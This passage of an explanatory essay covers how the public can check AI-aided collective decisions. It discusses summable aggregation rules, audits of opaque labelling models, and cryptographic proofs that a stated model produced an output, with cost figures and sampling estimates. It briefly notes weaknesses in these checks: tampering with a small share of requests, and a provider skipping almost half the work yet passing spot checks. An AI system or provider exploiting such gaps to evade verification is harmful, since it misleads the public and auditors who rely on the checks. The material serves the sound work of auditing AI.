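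Justified representation is a weak requirement, since a list of seven statements can satisfy it while omitting a view that 14% of participants hold. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that two very popular statements might satisfy it alone, leaving the other five unconstrained. A stricter version requires each statement to represent about the same number of people, but the list can still contain near-duplicates. The votes are also incomplete, because nobody reads thousands of statements. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) therefore treats selecting a representative list from partial votes as an open computational problem. An auditor could ask a random sample of participants to fill in the missing votes.

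Another option is to ask whether people on the losing side accept the process. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) connects a model's predictions to interviews that participants can inspect, and evaluates whether people feel heard and trust the outcome. Acceptance matters, but people can accept an inaccurate summary.

### Should AI aggregators use only summable rules?

The case for local checking of elections suggests an argument about AI. Parts of it have defenders, but the full argument is a reconstruction:

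1. A collective decision is legitimate only if the public can check it.
2. The public can check it only if short local summaries determine the result.
3. AI aggregators should therefore use only summable rules.

In *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), Syed, Zanker and Silaghi study how a platform chooses which arguments to show people before a vote. They argue that in a binding process, the platform may use only a published rule that anyone can recompute from public evidence. Their seven criteria for the rule include giving the same output every time and never interpreting the text. They accept that an AI mediator can find more common ground than a human one, but consider it unsuitable for binding decisions if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning, just as an accurate vote count would be unsuitable if nobody could audit it. Grossi similarly prefers explicit algorithms for high-stakes decisions,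 even if they give only approximate answers, because replicating a language model's computation isn't feasible.

To estimate how much their requirement reduces coverage of the available reasons, Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulations. On a scale from 0 to 1, their rule's coverage was only 0.035 below the most any selection method could achieve. But when every simulated comment gave proper reasons, random selection covered just as many, so the gap is small partly because it's easy to score well on this measure. Their rule did better than random selection when many comments gave no reasons, and it showed the important reasons earlier. It didn't stop coordinated groups from flooding the system with similar comments, which cut coverage from 0.81 to 0.44, or to 0.34 under a simpler version of the rule.

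The comparison with vote counting supports the objection to opaque models less than its proponents claim. Nobody has to reconstruct what a ballot scanner's software does if auditors can check its output against the paper ballots. By the same reasoning, an opaque model is acceptable for labeling comments if the public can check the labels against the comments. The objection is much stronger against an AI mediator whose statement makes no testable claim.

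Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, question whether there is anything to check. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, so AI summaries should guide public discussion and never make binding decisions. This is a good reason to require less of a discussion tool than of a binding vote, but checking is still useful. The eleven ballots for Ash, Birch and Cedar also had no winner independent of the rule, yet officials could still get the winner wrong after choosing a rule.

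Public checking does not require short summaries, since auditors can confirm an instant runoff from a sample and outsiders can rerun it from published records. Summable rules also would not solve the main problem with AI aggregators. The count of 56% to 44% is already summable, but if the labels are wrong, the regional totals and their sum will be wrong too. A summable rule is a sensible choice for the final step when it has no drawbacks, but the labels still need a separate check.

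### Proofs that a stated model ran

Cryptography offers another way to check a result without a short summary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a response. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a particular response.

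These proofs now take much less time to produce. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

| System | Model | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
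| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip | 17 seconds per 1,024 tokens |

The rows are not directly comparable, because *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole generated responses and the systems ran on different hardware. FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Each 1,024-token proof takes up about 19 megabytes, and committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

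Suppose each comment, with its instructions and label, takes 200 tokens, and the agency sends the model five comments per request. Proving all two million labels would take one H100 about 42 days. The proofs would fill 7.5 terabytes, and one computer would need 79 days to check them.

Sampling avoids most of this computation. If the agency first commits to the comments, the model and the labels, it only has to prove the requests selected by dice rolls. Reversing the 12-point lead would have required tampering with at least 6% of the requests, and a random sample of 49 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those. One chip could prove 49 requests in under eight minutes. Combining proofs with election-style sampling in this way is an inference, but researchers already use sampling to check a single run of a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*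 (2026) describes a method that checks only part of the computation. It commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a full proof, but its proof is about 18 times as large as zkLLM's.

The model covered by a proof may not be exactly the one in use. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a whole-number version of a model agreed with the original only after the researchers kept more precision in the intermediate values. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that full proofs cover a whole-number version that can differ from the model providers run, so an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof. An agency could avoid this problem by making the whole-number version's labels the official ones. Song's method instead checks random parts of the original computation, but at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the work on every response and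 still pass.

Other methods cost less but require more trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists secure chips, which require trust in the manufacturer, and repeated runs by several providers, at least one of which must be honest. If the comments and the model are both public, outsiders can run the model again for at most about a seventieth of the cost of a proof. Proofs are most useful when either the comments or the model must stay secret.

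A valid proof shows that the stated model produced the labels, but the labels can still be wrong, for example if the model misreads sarcasm as support. People can test the labels behind the 56% to 44% result by reading a few hundred comments, whatever software produced the labels, so a proof adds little. It adds more for a free-text summary, because it can show that nobody edited the text or secretly changed the instructions. Proving only a sample of requests protects a summary less well, since tampering with the one request that writes the final text could change all of it, so the agency would have to prove that request every time.
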